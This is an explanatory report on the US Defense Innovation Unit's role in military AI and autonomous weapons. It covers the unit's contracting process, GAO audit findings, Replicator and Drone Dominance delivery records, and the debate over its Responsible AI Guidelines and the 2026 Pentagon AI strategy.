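# The debate over the Defense Innovation Unit's role in military AI and autonomous weapons

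## What the Defense Innovation Unit does and what is disputed

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) is an office of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) that looks for commercial technology with a military use, pays companies to adapt and test it, and helps the armed services buy what works. Since 2025 the Trump administration has called the Pentagon the Department of War, and both names appear in official documents. DIU's projects have included data services that detect interference with satellite navigation, robots that search the sea floor and small drones that fly indoors. Supporters see DIU as a way to fix a purchasing system that is too slow for modern war. Some critics fear that it rewards speed over testing, ethics and human control of force, while others complain that it delivers less than it promises.

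### From introductions to "combat power"

Defense Secretary Ash Carter founded DIU in April 2015, with headquarters in Mountain View, California. Defense leaders had recognized that the innovations they needed increasingly came from commercial markets, and above all from Silicon Valley start-ups, according to *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Doug Beck, a former Apple executive who later ran DIU, went further, telling Congress that private investment was driving technology forward much faster than the traditional defense sector could.

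At first DIU mostly introduced technology companies to the military. In May 2016 the Pentagon gave it the task of paying companies for prototypes, and DIU created a new competitive process for choosing them, called the commercial solutions opening. By 2023 DIU's leaders were telling the rest of the Pentagon that the prototypes had proved their point but had limited effect, partly because the department struggles to buy new technology in large numbers and DIU was badly placed to fix that. They responded with "DIU 3.0", which aimed to deliver technology at scale. DIU put more of its staff inside the combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations, and took a central part in Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years.

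Beck resigned in August 2025. Albon (2025), in *Defense Innovation Unit head Doug Beck resigns*, reported that the circumstances were unclear and that DIU declined to comment. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, became acting director. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named Owen West, a Marine Corps veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader, as permanent director, and West took office on March 2. In his first memo to staff, West promised to invest "where speed, scale and lethality intersect" and to stop sustaining good science projects that lacked a very senior military sponsor, according to DefenseScoop's *Owen West takes helm of DIU, vows to ‘narrow’ investment priorities*.

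It is unclear how much of this is a change of task and how much a change of vocabulary. The Defense Innovation Unit (2026) described its core mission as unchanged when it announced West's appointment. But in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*, West (2026) told a House subcommittee in May that the only measure of transition that matters is combat power in the hands of troops. That is a harder test than DIU had used. Its statistics count a technology as having made the "transition" when it moves from a prototype to a production contract, which can happen well before troops have the equipment, or without their ever using it.

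### One purchase, from problem to production

A Navy project to replace a small unmanned undersea vehicle that finds and identifies objects on the ocean floor shows how DIU buys things. In a case like this, DIU staff first work out with the military partner what the problem is and whether companies already sell something that might solve it.

DIU then posts a public call on its website. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO)* (2026), the version of the rules in effect since March 13, 2026, says the call describes a problem broadly rather than specifying a product so that companies can propose solutions officials had not thought of. A company answers with a brief of about five pages or fifteen slides. Evaluators judge each brief against the problem, not against other briefs, and invite some of the companies with better briefs to pitch. At the pitch, a company must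 give a rough price, a schedule and any limits on the government's use of its intellectual property. Companies that succeed may write a full proposal and negotiate terms. For one project, to link government and commercial communication networks in space, GAO counted 132 initial proposals and nine eventual agreements.

DIU's process ends in an other transaction agreement, a type of contract generally exempt from federal procurement regulations. The Department of War's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2021), a web page for would-be suppliers, advertises such awards in as few as 60 to 90 days. GAO found that 85 percent of awards from fiscal years 2016 through 2023 missed the 90-day goal, with an average of about 172 days. That may still be quick by Pentagon standards, but it is nearly double the upper end of the advertised range. DIU officials told GAO that they would keep the target as an ideal but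 did not expect to reach it soon.

The company next builds and tests its prototype, usually over 12 to 24 months. A program manager and the official responsible for the agreement then decide in writing whether it succeeded. They can declare it a success if it met the project's key technical goals, satisfied the measures written into the agreement, or produced an especially favorable or unexpected result that justifies production. They can also declare one part of a prototype successful and send it to production while the company is still working on the rest.

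After that finding, the government may negotiate a production contract with the same company without a new competition. The Navy's purchase slowed down at this stage. Two undersea prototypes finished in 2019, and one of them moved to a Navy production contract only in 2023. DIU has far more control over the start of the process than the end, when a military service has to find long-term funding.

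### What the agreements avoid

An ordinary Pentagon contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's standard purchasing rules. Under an other transaction agreement, officials and the company negotiate most terms from scratch. According to *Defense Innovation Unit*, a guide for drone companies by the law firm Spencer Fane, bidders don't need certified cost and pricing data, an accounting system built to government standards, or the apparatus needed to comply with the regulation. A start-up that sells to civilians has none of these and would otherwise have to pay for them before its first military sale. The company also generally keeps ownership of the intellectual property it creates, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Work With Us* page. The chance to win a production contract without competing again is worth more than the prototype money, particularly to a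 young firm trying to raise capital.

Some controls remain. The law requires at least one of four conditions for a prototype agreement:

- a nontraditional contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part;
- all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
- industry shares the cost; or
- a senior procurement official approves an exception.

Federal rules on procurement ethics still apply, and GAO's head can examine companies' records when an agreement pays more than $5 million. A "nontraditional" company is any company that has not done Pentagon work under the full federal cost accounting standards in the past year, so GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) counts even Microsoft as nontraditional.

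The exemptions that attract start-ups worry overseers, because officials with less cost data have a harder time telling whether the government is paying too much. GAO found that of 18 weapon systems that began with prototype agreements, ten planned to switch to standard contracts for production, which officials said would give them a better view of costs. These were Army and space programs, so the finding is evidence about this type of agreement, not about DIU's use of it. The Pentagon committed over $16 billion to prototype agreements in fiscal year 2024, but GAO found that it does not systematically track the standard production contracts that follow them, so it cannot tell how often the prototypes lead to production.

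Another difficulty is that companies compete mainly on paper and in a pitch, and the winner may later receive a large production order without further competition. DIU reduces this risk when it pays several companies to build prototypes for the same problem, as it did for the undersea vehicle, but a project with a single prototype has no such check.

West told Congress that even after a fast agreement, commercial products often get stuck waiting for permission to run on military networks, access to classified facilities or a place to test. In September 2026, DIU announced a plan to speed up security clearances for start-ups, according to *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (Vincent, 2026).

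### Where autonomy begins

Much of the argument about DIU concerns weapons that can choose their own targets. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

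Suppose an operator sees a column of enemy tanks on a drone's camera and orders an attack on it. The radio link then fails, and the drone's software tracks the tanks and steers into one of them. The drone is semi-autonomous under the directive because a person selected the column, which counts as a specific target group. If the operator instead sends the same drone over a stretch of front with orders to hit any tank of a certain model that it recognizes, the drone is an autonomous weapon, because a model of tank does not count as a specific target group.

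A drone that needs no further approval to carry out the second attack is still autonomous even if the operator can call that attack off. The directive calls this kind of autonomous weapon "operator-supervised". But a one-way attack drone that a pilot steers by hand until impact seems to fall outside the directive, which excludes munitions that an operator guides manually.

The two tank-hunting drones could be identical machines that differ only in how commanders intend to use them, so a product brochure or test video will seldom show which kind of weapon DIU has bought. Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, while purely semi-autonomous ones do not. Both kinds must go through realistic testing, however DIU buys them. An other transaction agreement frees DIU from procurement regulations but not from the Pentagon's weapons policy.

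### DIU at the end of 2026

In January 2026 Hegseth made DIU a Field Activity, a status for organizations that provide a common service to several branches of the military. West has said this gives DIU permanence, but it did not simplify the chain of command. Under a December 2023 law, DIU's director reports directly to the defense secretary. Yet Michael (2026), in *Science and Technology Posture*, told Congress that the Pentagon had realigned DIU under his leadership. Both can be true if Michael sets the direction for the Pentagon's innovation offices while DIU's director still formally reports to the secretary, but outsiders will struggle to tell who made a given decision.

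In July 2026 West cut DIU's technology portfolios from seven to three. The old ones covered AI, autonomy, cyber, energy, human systems, space and emerging technology. DefenseScoop's *DIU reshaping its tech priorities and portfolio teams under new leadership* lists the replacements:

- drones and autonomous warfare, which takes in all unmanned systems and the core software for autonomy;
- "kill webs", the satellites, sensors, networks and command systems that connect the detection of a target to an attack on it; and
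- "10x" technologies, which promise very large improvements in price, speed or capability.

AI no longer has its own portfolio at DIU. West told DefenseScoop, in *DIU aims to reduce the military's 'cost per kill'*, that AI would be part of every area of the business. That may well mean more AI work, but it also makes that work harder to count. In the same interview, West promised public scorecards on contracting speed, fielded equipment and cost reduction.

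West did not stay at DIU long. On October 2, Vincent (2026) reported in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’* that West's deputy, Travis Metz, had become acting director. Metz is a former venture capital investor who had led the Drone Dominance Program, a billion-dollar effort to buy cheap attack drones in very large numbers. West went to run Project Agincourt, which is setting up a new Autonomous Warfare Command. He was still in that job on November 30, when he signed a memo on the command's deadlines. Vincent (2026) obtained the memo and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

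### Four disputes and three kinds of evidence

People disagree about whether DIU's prototypes become equipment that troops have and use. They also disagree about whether DIU's speed leads it to neglect responsible AI practices, including its own 2021 Responsible AI Guidelines. A third dispute is whether DIU hastens the arrival of lethal autonomous weapons or only supplies drones and software that leave the choice of target to people. The last is how much DIU shapes Pentagon policy and how much it carries out what defense secretaries and Congress have already decided.

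Audits mainly provide evidence about what DIU delivers. GAO's auditors can obtain internal records and track agreements, dates and dollars, which nobody outside government can do reliably. But they relied on data from DIU, their award figures stop at fiscal year 2023, and they closely examined only six projects, chosen partly for their higher cost.

Policy documents show what officials required, who had authority to approve it and what changed between versions. They are good evidence of DIU's formal influence but much weaker evidence of what staff did, because staff can ignore a guideline for years while it remains in force.

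Case reports, mostly by journalists, describe what happened in particular tests or programs. These reports come closest to addressing lethal autonomy, but they often rely on unnamed officials and leaked documents, and reporters have more reason to write about a drone that failed than one that worked.

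## Audits and delivery counts: does DIU get technology to troops?

GAO's February 2025 audit is still the most thorough outside check on what DIU delivers. Over almost two years, auditors reviewed DIU's award records from fiscal years 2016 through 2023, compared them with its annual reports and judged them reliable. The six projects they examined closely are not a representative sample, and GAO interviewed the intended users of only three. The audit therefore shows how many agreements DIU signed much better than it shows how useful the products were.

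### How often prototypes reach production

In those eight years DIU made 450 prototype awards, and GAO reported in its summary that 51 percent of completed prototypes moved to production. The share of all awards that led to production is lower, because not every award resulted in a completed prototype. For example, if DIU made 200 awards, companies completed 100 of the prototypes, and 51 of those moved to production, the transition rate would be 51 percent of completed prototypes but 25.5 percent of awards.

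The real gap is wider, because GAO found that 62 of the 450 agreements, or about 14 percent, had led to production. Some of the others were still under way in 2023. DIU also often pays several companies to work on the same problem, and the audit's main text describes the 51 percent as a share of projects with at least one completed prototype, not a share of prototypes. If DIU pays four companies and the Navy then buys from one, the project has succeeded even though three of the four agreements did not lead to production. GAO's wording mixes projects and agreements, so it isn't clear exactly how DIU calculated the 51 percent. Judging DIU by the 14 percent is too harsh, because it never intended to buy every competing design. But a start-up with a prototype award should not expect a 51 percent chance of steady sales.

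DIU officials told GAO that a transition rate of about 50 percent reflected a reasonable amount of risk. That seems fair, because an office that tries unfamiliar products should have some failures, and a rate near 100 percent would suggest that DIU was buying things the services would have bought anyway. A prototype can also work but fail to transition because the military office that wanted it cannot find long-term funding. However, DIU set transition targets only in some years, so it could not tell whether it was doing well even by its own standards.

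Two of GAO's six projects show that counts of transitions or production contracts don't reliably show whether people are using a technology. The most expensive of the six, at $52.2 million, was a design for a more efficient aircraft with its wings blended into its body. GAO recorded one of the project's two agreements as having transitioned, but to an Air Force contract for further prototyping, so troops will not fly the aircraft soon. GAO listed no production contract for any prototype in the project to detect interference with satellite navigation, but officials said that three of the four were already supplying data for operations in several organizations.

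### Ceilings, spending and a larger budget

Dollar figures for DIU's results need similar care. In its annual report for fiscal year 2022, DIU counted 17 transitions with combined contract ceilings of $1.3 billion. A ceiling is the most the government may spend under a contract. The government may order far less, and what it orders may take years to arrive.

For the whole period, GAO reported that the government had obligated, or legally committed, about $1.7 billion for prototypes, and that the production deals that followed had combined ceilings of more than $5.5 billion. Those ceilings are limits on spending, and GAO did not report how much the government actually spent on production, so the two figures don't show that each prototype dollar led to more than three dollars of production.

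More than 90 percent of the $1.7 billion came from the military services and DIU's other partners. This is some of the better evidence in DIU's favor, because the partners had other uses for the money and chose to spend it on DIU's projects. It also means that DIU shares the credit for the results with them.

DIU's own budget was small for most of this time. Its research and development funding, including that of two smaller offices it has absorbed, was $87 million in fiscal year 2022 and $185 million in 2023, then jumped to $983 million in 2024. Congress added about $589 million of the 2024 total for fielding, beyond the Pentagon's request. The budget seems to have stayed near that level, since West told DefenseScoop in July 2026 that DIU had "a healthy billion-dollar budget."

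The audit's award data stop just before DIU's budget jumped. It would be unfair to judge the 62 transitions against a billion-dollar budget, because DIU achieved them with far less. For the same reason, DIU's record from 2016 to 2023 cannot show whether the extra money has bought anything. GAO also examined how DIU planned to judge its results after 2023, and its findings were not encouraging.

### Goals without numbers

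Before 2023 DIU had five performance goals. GAO found that only two had targets and deadlines, the ones for how quickly DIU awards agreements and how quickly companies finish prototypes. The goal of getting technology to troops had no consistent target. When DIU announced DIU 3.0, its shift toward delivering technology at scale, it planned to have new measures ready by February 2024. In September 2024 officials told GAO that they still had none and were focusing on carrying out the strategy and spending the budget.

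GAO made six recommendations, and DIU agreed with all of them. Three were for DIU to set measurable goals, collect data on progress toward them, and use those data in decisions. Another was to align the goals of the two absorbed offices with its own. The remaining two were to work out how to assess the progress of a group of Pentagon innovation offices that DIU leads, and then to assess it.

All six were still open in August 2026, according to GAO's page on the audit. The page's newest entries are from May 2025, when DIU reported that a working group would set numerical targets and that its assessment for fiscal year 2026 would include them. "Open" means that GAO has not yet accepted the work as finished, so DIU may have done more than the page shows. Still, 18 months after the audit, there was no public sign that DIU had completed the first step.

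### Replicator

Replicator did have a delivery target and a deadline. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023 that the Pentagon would field thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose in combat, within 18 to 24 months. She wanted them to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. A steering group under Hicks led the effort, and DIU chaired the working group that had to carry it out.

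Replicator included small unmanned boats. DIU asked companies for proposals in January 2024 and had signed agreements by that August, which is quick for the Pentagon. GAO described the number of agreements only as "unspecified". Pentagon officials kept most of Replicator's quantities secret, which may have made military sense but also made it hard for outsiders to see whether the program was on schedule. In January 2025, with a new administration about to take office, *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025) reported doubts about whether the program would last.

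By the August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon reportedly had hundreds of systems, not thousands. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the systems were immature when officials chose them or proved unreliable, while others cost too much or took too long to build in large numbers. It also reported that officials struggled to find software that could coordinate many drones from different manufacturers. This is difficult because each company's drone has its own controls and its own way of transmitting sensor data, and a commander who wants fifty of them to search an area together needs software that can direct them all.

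A Navy test off California in the summer of 2025 showed how such software can fail. Reuters reported that one drone boat stalled and, while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another company's boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. In a separate test a few weeks earlier, a drone boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. DIU had bought some of the technology in the tests. After the collision, it paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats.

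The two accidents are significant because they happened weeks before the date by which the Pentagon had promised working equipment, and because they involved the kind of software that was delaying the rest of Replicator. Two accidents are too few to establish a failure rate. Tests are meant to find faults before they matter, so if DIU tests its prototypes hard enough, some will crash.

The Pentagon then moved Replicator's work from DIU to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) under US Special Operations Command. The Pentagon probably would not have moved the program so soon after its deadline if it had been meeting its target, though a new administration may reorganize a program for reasons that have little to do with performance.

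William Hartung, a critic of military spending at the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a more restrained US foreign policy, has long argued that the Pentagon and its suppliers, including newer technology firms, promise more from new weapons than the weapons can do. Replicator supports his argument in that it delivered fewer systems than the Pentagon had promised.

Former DIU leaders have replied that the larger aim was to change how the Pentagon buys. GAO had already recorded, months before the August 2025 deadline, that DIU and its partners intended Replicator to create a process that the Pentagon and the services could repeat. But that was only one of two aims announced at the start, and nothing in the original promise suggests that the thousands of systems, the only part of it anyone could check, were secondary.

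Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon's buying habits have changed. West told Congress that a November 2025 strategy made DIU's competitive process and other transaction agreements the default way of buying software across the Pentagon. This is a success for DIU, but perhaps not for Replicator, because DIU had been using both since 2016. To show that Replicator made a difference, its defenders would need evidence that it led later programs to buy drones faster or in greater numbers. DIU had set no measures that could supply that evidence.

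### The Drone Dominance Program

The Drone Dominance Program, which DIU helps run, has the far larger goal of buying more than 200,000 small, lethal drones by 2027. West put the budget at $1.1 billion over 18 months, or about $5,500 per drone if the money covers all of them. Most are first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies into a target while watching through the drone's camera.

The program buys drones in four rounds, each beginning with a competition called a Gauntlet. Military operators design the trials, fly the companies' drones and score them, and the best performers receive orders. Companies therefore have to show that their drones fly before they get a production order, which answers the objection that DIU's suppliers compete mainly on paper. A company that loses can improve its drone and enter the next round. The Pentagon expects each round to bring larger orders and lower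 prices.

The first Gauntlet began in February 2026 at Fort Benning in Georgia. The 11 winners were supposed to deliver half of their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. The latest detailed count is from August 25, more than five months after the competition ended. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) found that the program's public tracker showed 13,440 of the 22,320 drones ordered had been delivered, or about 60 percent. Three companies had finished, most of the others had delivered about half, and one had delivered none.

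The size of the order is in doubt. In June 2026 the Department of War quoted Travis Metz, then DIU's deputy director, as saying that it had ordered 30,000 drones. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the tracker showed 20,000 that month and that one winning company had not yet received a contract. In August the tracker still showed well under 30,000. Perhaps the larger figure includes orders that officials had planned but not yet placed. If the order was for 30,000, companies had delivered about 45 percent of it.

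After delivery, the military still has to inspect and accept the drones. By June the company Neros had shipped all 2,400 drones in its order, but the government had accepted only 1,040 of them and none of the 560 that other companies had sent. In August the tracker still listed every drone from three companies as awaiting inspection. Roblin suggested that inspectors might have found problems with parts, or that the delay might be bureaucratic and not the manufacturers' fault.

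A shortage of parts fairly clearly caused the delays. US law bars the military from using many Chinese components, and American and European suppliers do not yet make enough motors, batteries, sensors and chips to replace them. Officials knew about the shortage and placed large orders partly to persuade suppliers to expand. But the problem has persisted. According to The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family*, most of the start-ups competing for a later $300 million in contracts failed to produce a drone without Chinese parts.

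Even so, Drone Dominance's total of more than 13,000 drones in about five months is far higher than Replicator's in two years. The comparison somewhat favors Drone Dominance, since a small, remotely piloted attack drone is much easier to build than an unmanned boat or a group of drones that coordinate with one another. But the program has at least shown that the Pentagon can buy thousands of cheap drones. There is no public information on how many of them are with combat units or how well they work there.

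DIU reported better test results in the second Gauntlet, at Fort Carson in Colorado, where operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone from 19 companies. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) quotes DIU as saying that all 11 types tested at long distance reached 15 kilometers, whereas only 24 percent of drones in the first Gauntlet had reached 10. Performance probably did improve, but the size of the improvement is unclear because the newer figure seems to count types of drone and the older one individual drones. A type that reached 15 kilometers once and crashed nine times might still count as a success. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners, so the share of flights that succeeded would be more useful to know.

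It is also getting harder to tell which deliveries are DIU's. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had that year sent more than 25,000 unmanned and counter-drone systems to US Central Command, which covers the Middle East. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026), more than 24,000 were counter-drone systems, about 1,300 were attack drones and about 100 were unmanned boats or undersea vehicles. The Pentagon credited these deliveries to a separate office for unmanned systems. Vincent reported that West became that office's chief executive when he went on leave from DIU, and DIU had been serving as the office's main link to commercial companies. DIU may well have contributed, but the announcement does not show how much.

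### Scorecards and "cost per kill"

West seemed to accept GAO's main complaint. He told Congress in May 2026 that DIU would "measure everything". In July he promised public scorecards, which he told DefenseScoop would also go to Congress and DIU's board. The measures of fielded equipment and cost reduction were due later that summer.

The promised scorecard does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, and Metz has been responsible for it since West left in October. The closest thing is the Drone Dominance tracker, which lists each company's orders, deliveries and inspections, a level of detail outsiders never had for Replicator. The tracker has sometimes embarrassed the program, which counts in its favor.

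West has talked about "cost per kill" more than any other measure, and Hegseth has told DIU to reduce it dramatically. The reasoning is that the United States wins its engagements but often spends far more than its enemies, for example by firing an expensive missile at a cheap drone. In a long war, the side that spends less on each exchange can keep fighting. West has not published a formula, and the result depends heavily on what it includes.

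Suppose one drone costs $4,000 and kills its target on one flight in ten, while another costs $12,000 and does so on one flight in two. The first costs $40,000 per kill and the second $24,000. The measure should count the drones that missed, so that it rewards reliability. If it looked mainly at purchase price, it would favor the wrong drone. In peacetime there are no kills to count, so officials would have to estimate hit rates from trials, where the weather may be good and nobody is jamming the radio.

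Suppose the military fires 20 of the better drones, for $240,000, and reports ten enemy fighters killed. If two of the dead were civilians, the true cost per enemy killed was $30,000, not $24,000. The mistake makes the weapon look cheaper, and the figure doesn't show that civilians died. An office under pressure to lower its cost per kill would have little reason to look hard for such mistakes.

The measure is also a poor fit for much of DIU's work. A service that detects interference with satellite navigation and a robot that finds mines don't kill anyone, though either might save many lives. West said the idea extends beyond drones and is easiest to think of as using machines in place of Americans in danger. That goal is sensible, but it is different and would need its own measure. None of the measures West listed in July covered how often equipment fails once troops have it or how many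 civilians it harms.

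## Policy documents: responsible AI, speed and DIU's influence

In November 2021 DIU published its Responsible AI Guidelines, a procedure for asking, before anyone relies on an AI system, how it might fail and whom it might harm. The guidelines are the main evidence that DIU can be careful as well as fast. In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that gave "responsible AI" a very different meaning.

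### From principles to worksheets

The guidelines are meant to put into practice five ethics principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers that is separate from DIU despite its name, had recommended them. Smith (2022), in *DoD Responsible AI (RAI) Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, reproduces the official wording, which amounts to this:

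- Responsible: staff use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for what the AI does.
- Equitable: the Pentagon takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology, and others can audit its data and design.
- Reliable: each system has well-defined uses, and testing covers those uses for as long as the system is in service.
- Governable: people can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off.

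MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that the board had consulted critics of military AI during its study, including Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher who had helped organize protests against the company's Pentagon work. A spokesperson for the AI Now Institute, where Whittaker then worked, replied that she had attended one meeting, where she argued with senior board members, and that the board had never meaningfully consulted her. The dispute is about how the board arrived at the principles, but it has sometimes been mistaken for one about DIU's guidelines, which came later and had different authors.

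Few people would object to the principles, but they don't give engineers specific steps to follow. Jared Dunnmon, then DIU's technical director for AI, told Federal News Network that there was a wide gap between stating them and acting on them in a particular program. DIU worked with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute to turn the principles into worksheets for three stages of a project.

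During planning, the company and its military partner write down what task the AI will do, how they will measure success and how well the current method works. They also record where the data come from, who will use the system and whom it might harm. During development, the company writes and tests the software, considers what flawed data could do to it and plans for audits. After deployment, the questions are whether the system still works as conditions change, whether new data have made it worse and whether new harms have appeared.

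### One project through the three stages

One of the two case studies DIU published with the guidelines was a project called Countering Foreign Malign Influence. The software company Quantifind supplied a tool that searches public and commercially available data for criminal networks and maps the links between people and organizations. The tool searches more material than an analyst could read, but a mistake could connect an innocent person to a criminal with the same name.

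Quantifind's *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department’s “Ethical Principles for AI”* describes how the exercise's written questions gave officials and engineers a way to discuss known problem areas early, during planning. In development, one choice was whether to use larger language models, which performed better but could bring biases and uneven results. For instance, a model with a higher average score might do worse on names from one language.

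Another lesson is that the company has to keep measuring both the individual models and the whole system, especially once analysts are using the tool. Suppose one model finds names in a document, a second matches each name to the right person and a third identifies a link between two people. If each is right 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 86 percent of the time. Checking the models only one by one would therefore make the tool seem more accurate than it is.

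The example is encouraging, but it comes from a company with a product to sell. Quantifind also wrote that the guidelines mirrored many practices it already followed. That makes it hard to say what the guidelines changed, and a company without those practices would have been a better test.

### What DIU learned in 2022

The Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* covers 11 companies that tried the guidelines on active prototypes. Most of the changes it describes are procedural. One company did not want to explain how it checked for bias because it feared giving away its algorithm. DIU resolved this by promising confidentiality and asking for a description of the company's measures instead of its source code. Other companies gave answers too short to assess. DIU recommended that program managers say at the start how much detail they want. It estimated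 that each worksheet would take two to six hours at each stage, and longer for risky projects. It also recommended including this work in the project's statement of work so that companies could plan and charge for it.

The review shows that the procedure was weakest after deployment, when people could get hurt. In many cases the Pentagon had neither the staff nor the tools to monitor a system's performance and relied on the company to monitor itself. Military customers rarely set aside money for monitoring. Most companies that had reached this stage were slow or reluctant to share their plans for running and maintaining their models unless the government specifically required it. DIU added that defense staff needed training to audit AI and that, as far as it knew, nobody in the Pentagon had yet audited a deployed system.

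DIU told companies that success on the worksheets meant raising and documenting the issues, and that they did not have to resolve them. A contract may require a company to follow the guidelines, but DIU decides whether the company's answers are acceptable, and no law defines compliance.

DIU was candid about these weaknesses, but its own staff ran the trials and wrote the review. The review does not name any project they stopped or give the number of faults they found. No outside evaluation of the guidelines seems to have been published.

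### Do early checks save time?

Supporters of the guidelines argue that they make projects faster. John Stockton, a co-founder of Quantifind, said in the Pentagon's announcement that they could speed up adoption by exposing "potentially show-stopping issues" early (Vergun, *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*). If a team discovers in the first month that its training data come from clear water but the Navy's mines lie in murky water, it can collect other data, whereas after 18 months it may have to start again.

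The best evidence for this view comes from Dunnmon, who told Federal News Network that some military partners worked through what maintaining an AI system would take and doubted that it was worth the trouble. He said DIU replied that they might be right. An office that wanted only to sell AI would not have said that, and a project that ends in planning costs very little.

The rest of the evidence is more limited. In Emerj's *The DIU's Responsible AI Guidelines*, Dunnmon and Carol Smith of Carnegie Mellon wrote that the work had accelerated programs and helped avoid bad outcomes, but they gave no figures. DIU reported in its review that companies that understood responsible AI well also tended to perform better overall. The guidelines may have helped these companies, or good engineers may simply be better at both writing software and filling in the worksheets. To tell the difference, DIU would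 have to compare similar projects with and without the guidelines.

The worksheets seem to take little time. DIU estimates that completing one at each of three stages would take 6 to 18 hours, in a project that usually lasts one to two years. Staffing is the larger burden. Each project had a program manager, a technical expert and support from a dedicated team that included ethics specialists. DIU could provide those people for 11 companies, but many Pentagon offices have nobody to do this work.

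Critics' more basic complaint was that the guidelines do not mention autonomous weapons, an omission VentureBeat noted, citing MIT Technology Review. Bryce Goodman of DIU, who co-wrote the guidelines, replied that they were not meant to be a cure-all. He said they could not reliably fix biased data or a badly chosen algorithm, and might not apply to proposed systems with no route to responsible deployment.

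This reply is only partly fair, because the critics were asking about a particular use of AI, not for a cure for everything. A stronger reply would have been that Directive 3000.09 already governs autonomous weapons, whoever buys them. Even so, the uses DIU listed in 2021 were predicting health problems, underwater autonomy, predicting when equipment needs maintenance, and analyzing supply chains. DIU now prioritizes drones and "kill webs", and the early trials provide little evidence of how well the worksheets would work for them.

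DIU also has a conflict of interest, because it promotes the projects it is checking and its reputation benefits when one reaches production. Outside reviewers with the power to stop a project would be more independent, but they might learn less, since companies are more likely to admit a flaw to a partner than to an enforcer. DIU's review recommended that companies be able to disclose risks without fear of legal consequences. One way to get some independence and some candor would be to leave the worksheets with DIU and have outsiders audit a sample of them later.

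### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) set out the new AI strategy in a six-page memo from Hegseth dated January 9. Its passage on "responsible AI" omits all five principles and doesn't mention harm to civilians, although under DIU's guidelines people were supposed to ask whom a system might harm. Hegseth instead ordered the Pentagon to avoid models whose ideological "tuning" makes their answers less truthful, and to use models whose suppliers don't restrict lawful military uses.

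Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under such a contract, the military could let a company's model choose targets without human approval if the law allowed it, even if the company's terms forbid customers to do so.

In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The main limit would then be the Pentagon's own policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon can rewrite that policy. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that the strategy did not explicitly rescind the earlier preference for human control, but warned that commanders might interpret the combination differently or ignore the older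 policy.

The strategy also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules that Congress has not written into law. Hegseth's list of possible "blockers" includes testing, certification, contracting and data sharing. DIU's guidelines are not law, so the board could presumably waive them. It is unclear what the board has waived so far.

Hegseth's main reason was speed. He described military AI as a race and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted troops to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, which a year-long review would make impossible. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* described the memo as partly a response to China's military buildup and quoted Emil Michael as saying the Pentagon had never used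 AI to its full potential. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth called delays in testing and contracting "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

People can die when a useful system arrives late, and a government may reasonably object to a private company deciding which lawful operations it can carry out. But that objection is strongest when the law is detailed and outsiders can see how officials apply it.

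Warren complained that neither is the case. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on classified networks, but it did not publish the terms. Warren argued that a standard allowing all lawful uses leaves room for serious violations of civil liberties and harm to civilians. She asked for the contract language, the safeguards and the method for checking targets that AI suggests. The Pentagon's public evidence of success had been that 1.3 million employees were using its AI tools, which does not measure the tools' accuracy.

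The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, put more weight on testing. In its report *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) argued that the Pentagon was speeding up its use of AI while sharply cutting its capacity to test major weapons and assess risks to civilians. They cited DIU's fast-tracked contracts for experimental drones as one sign of the rush. They also doubted that a human check would be enough, because operators may become too willing to accept an algorithm's recommendations. They warned that automating lethal targeting without enough human oversight may violate the laws of war.

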